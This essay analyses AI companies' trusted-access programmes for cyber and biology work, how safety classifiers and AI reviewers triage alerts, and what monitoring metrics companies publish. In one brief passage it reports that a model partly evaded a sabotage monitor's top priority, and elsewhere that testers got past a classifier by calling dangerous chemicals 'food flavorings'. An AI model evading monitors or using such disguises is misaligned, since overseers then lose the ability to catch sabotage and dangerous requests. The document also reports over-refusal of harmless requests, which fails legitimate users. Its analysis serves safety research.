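Trusted access means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose a company has verified. It suits the high-risk tier, where a company can't tell from a request's wording who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a pilot for security professionals.

A user's level of access has a large effect on what they can do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to requests about a published software flaw differ across three levels. The default model refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. A verified defender gets the code, but not help running it against a live system. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, helps with both.

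Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers in August, when many defenders were still running into frequent refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for exploit demonstrations and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks used to test defences.

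Anthropic also has three tiers, which apply to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (updated October 2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer at present |
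| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Verification therefore narrows some categories for some people but leaves the most severe ones unchanged.

Verifying professionals could also make alerts much more informative. Suppose 1,000 users a day trigger an alert for exploit development, of whom 998 are professionals and two are attackers. If 90% of the professionals get verified and stop triggering that alert, about 100 professionals and the two attackers remain. The share of alerts that come from attackers rises from 0.2% to about 2%, with no change to the classifier.

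This benefit depends on how the company treats verified users' alerts. OpenAI keeps monitoring the people in its programmes, and Anthropic requires most of its verified users to let it retain their data. If a company sent all of these users' flagged work to the same reviewers as before, professionals would avoid the blocks, but the review queue would be no shorter. The company could instead review verified users in a separate queue, using rules that allow for their work.

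#### Who is left out

Some people who need dual-use help cannot get verified, or cannot do so in time. Anthropic's programme excludes users of its free plan, and independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have operated for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. OpenAI restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, which affects honest defenders there as well as attackers.

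Trusted access works best for organisations that apply before they need it, because delays matter most during an attack. A company that has never applied and discovers a break-in on Friday evening would wait until Sunday, even if Anthropic met its two-day target. Hugging Face's investigators had the same problem in July when their usual model refused to help.

Biology access programmes are narrower still. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is for vetted organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a specialised biology model available only to trusted institutions and their qualified scientists. Students with homework questions and patients with lab results can't use either, so the company still needs a classifier that can tell their ordinary questions from dangerous ones.

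#### What happens if someone abuses a verified account

Verification lowers the chance that a request is harmful, but an attacker who takes over a verified account could do more damage. A criminal who stole a Red Team account could get help with exploits that the public models block. The theft would be hard to detect from the requests alone, because a penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack.

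Both companies therefore put much of their effort into preventing theft. OpenAI requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. Anthropic requires organisations to confirm that they replace API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. It will stop allowing long-lived keys in the Defense tier on 15 December 2026. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they carry out background checks on staff.

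These measures don't stop an authorised person from choosing an unauthorised target. In OpenAI's example of an exploit against a live system, the prompt includes a web address but no evidence that the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI tells developers that trusted access does not define what their agents may act on, and that they should check each sensitive action against the approved scope. If a developer does this badly, the AI company may find out only from its own monitoring or from the victim.

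Both companies can restrict or withdraw access, which limits how long an abuser can continue, though the first successful attack may already have happened. Outsiders would need to know how many verified accounts criminals stole or misused, and how many professionals avoided a block, to judge whether trusted access reduces severe misuse overall.

### An AI model as the first reviewer

An AI model can read far more alerts than a team of people, and companies already use such models to decide which alerts people review. A model's value in this role depends on how many threats it wrongly dismisses. OpenAI's 2025 reasoning monitor had a recall of about 84% on hard cases, meaning it missed about 16% of what it should have flagged. That figure is a useful benchmark for the company in the earlier example, which had 63,959 alerts but could review only 5,000 a day.

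If an AI reviewer keeps 84% of the real violations of each kind and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, about 13,000 alerts remain. The first two rows of the table repeat the results without AI review. The last row uses a more lenient setting for alerts from the severe-threat detector. This setting keeps 98% of the threats but dismisses only half of the false alarms.

| Arrangement | Severe threats people see each day | Minor violations people see each day |
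|---|---|---|
| No AI review, one shared queue | 0.7 | 704 |
| No AI review, severe-threat alerts first | 9 | 0 |
| AI review, one shared queue | 2.9 | 2,894 |
| AI review, severe-threat alerts first | 7.6 | 2,705 |
| Lenient AI review, severe-threat alerts first | 8.8 | 1,500 |

AI review alone recovers only part of the loss, because the shared queue still contains thousands of minor violations. If reviewers also read severe alerts first and the AI uses the lenient setting, they see almost as many severe threats as with the narrow monitor, plus 1,500 minor violations.

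If the company widened an existing category instead of adding one, the AI reviewer would also have to judge severity, and attackers might be able to influence that judgment. In a related system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for sabotage, a model assigns each alert a priority, and top-priority alerts bring in the security team. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol had some success avoiding the top priority in a sabotage test.

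#### Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes

A second check adds much safety only if it catches cases the first one misses. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that its checks on prompts and answers often fail together. In biology, the prompt check missed 12.3% of cases and the answer check missed 10.3%. If the misses were independent, both checks would miss only about 1.3% of cases, but the two together missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, the two together missed 19.4%, compared with about 5% if the misses were independent. The comparison assumes that OpenAI scored both checks on the same cases.

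Some overlap is unsurprising because the same monitor performs both checks. An AI reviewer can share a classifier's weaknesses even if it is a separate model. Developers may train both on similar examples and give them the same policy, so both would miss a harm that the policy leaves out. A disguise that gets past one language model may also get past another.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers direct evidence from about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get help with weapons. Two classifiers built from language models tended to rank these exchanges in a similar order. The probe's ranking differed more from theirs, even though its developers had trained it on examples from the same source. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe helped more than a second classifier because it read the model's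 internal activity, while the classifiers read only the text.

Giving a reviewer more context can have a similar benefit. Testers got past the older design by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made its answer look harmless on its own. When a single classifier read the answer together with the request, the rate of high-risk attacks fell by about half. An AI reviewer that also sees an account's history might catch cases that are not apparent from the request or the answer.

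Having people check a random sample of the alerts the AI reviewer dismisses is a poor way to find severe threats. In the example with 84% recall, the AI dismisses about 51,000 alerts a day, of which one or two are severe. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen dismissed alerts every day would find a severe threat about once every five weeks.

### What companies would have to publish

A better test is for staff or outside experts to write realistic severe requests, disguise some of them, and send them through the live system without telling the reviewers. The share that someone recognises and acts on would measure the combined performance of the classifier, the AI reviewer, the queue and the human reviewers. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in that share from 95% to 90%, a company would need about 430 cases before a change and 430 after.

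Outsiders would need three other measurements to judge whether broadening had helped:

- **Severe share of alerts.** This would show whether minor cases were filling the queue. The company would have to keep its definition of "severe" fixed, or a looser definition could hide the problem.
- **Time to review.** The company should report how long severe alerts wait before someone decides what to do, including the slowest 5%, because an average can hide a few alerts that waited for days.
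- **Results by category before and after the change.** These should include recall, precision and the false positive rate on live traffic. A total for all categories could improve while the weapons detector got worse.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports recall separately for biology and cybersecurity, but only for the automated stages and on a fixed test set. Anthropic has published flag rates on live traffic, the results of attacks on its classifiers, and the drop in fallbacks after it narrowed Fable 5's categories. Neither the GPT-5.6 card nor Anthropic's posts about those changes report what share of alerts were severe or how long reviewers took.

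SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, provides the closest thing to an outside before-and-after comparison. It ran the same biology test on the safeguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra refused more of the dangerous requests, but it also refused almost five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI could not have shown that trade-off by publishing recall alone. The test can't isolate the monitor's effect because it counts the model's own refusals as well as the monitor's blocks, and the model changed between the two versions. It also doesn't cover what happens after a block, when a reviewer has to decide whether the sender is dangerous.
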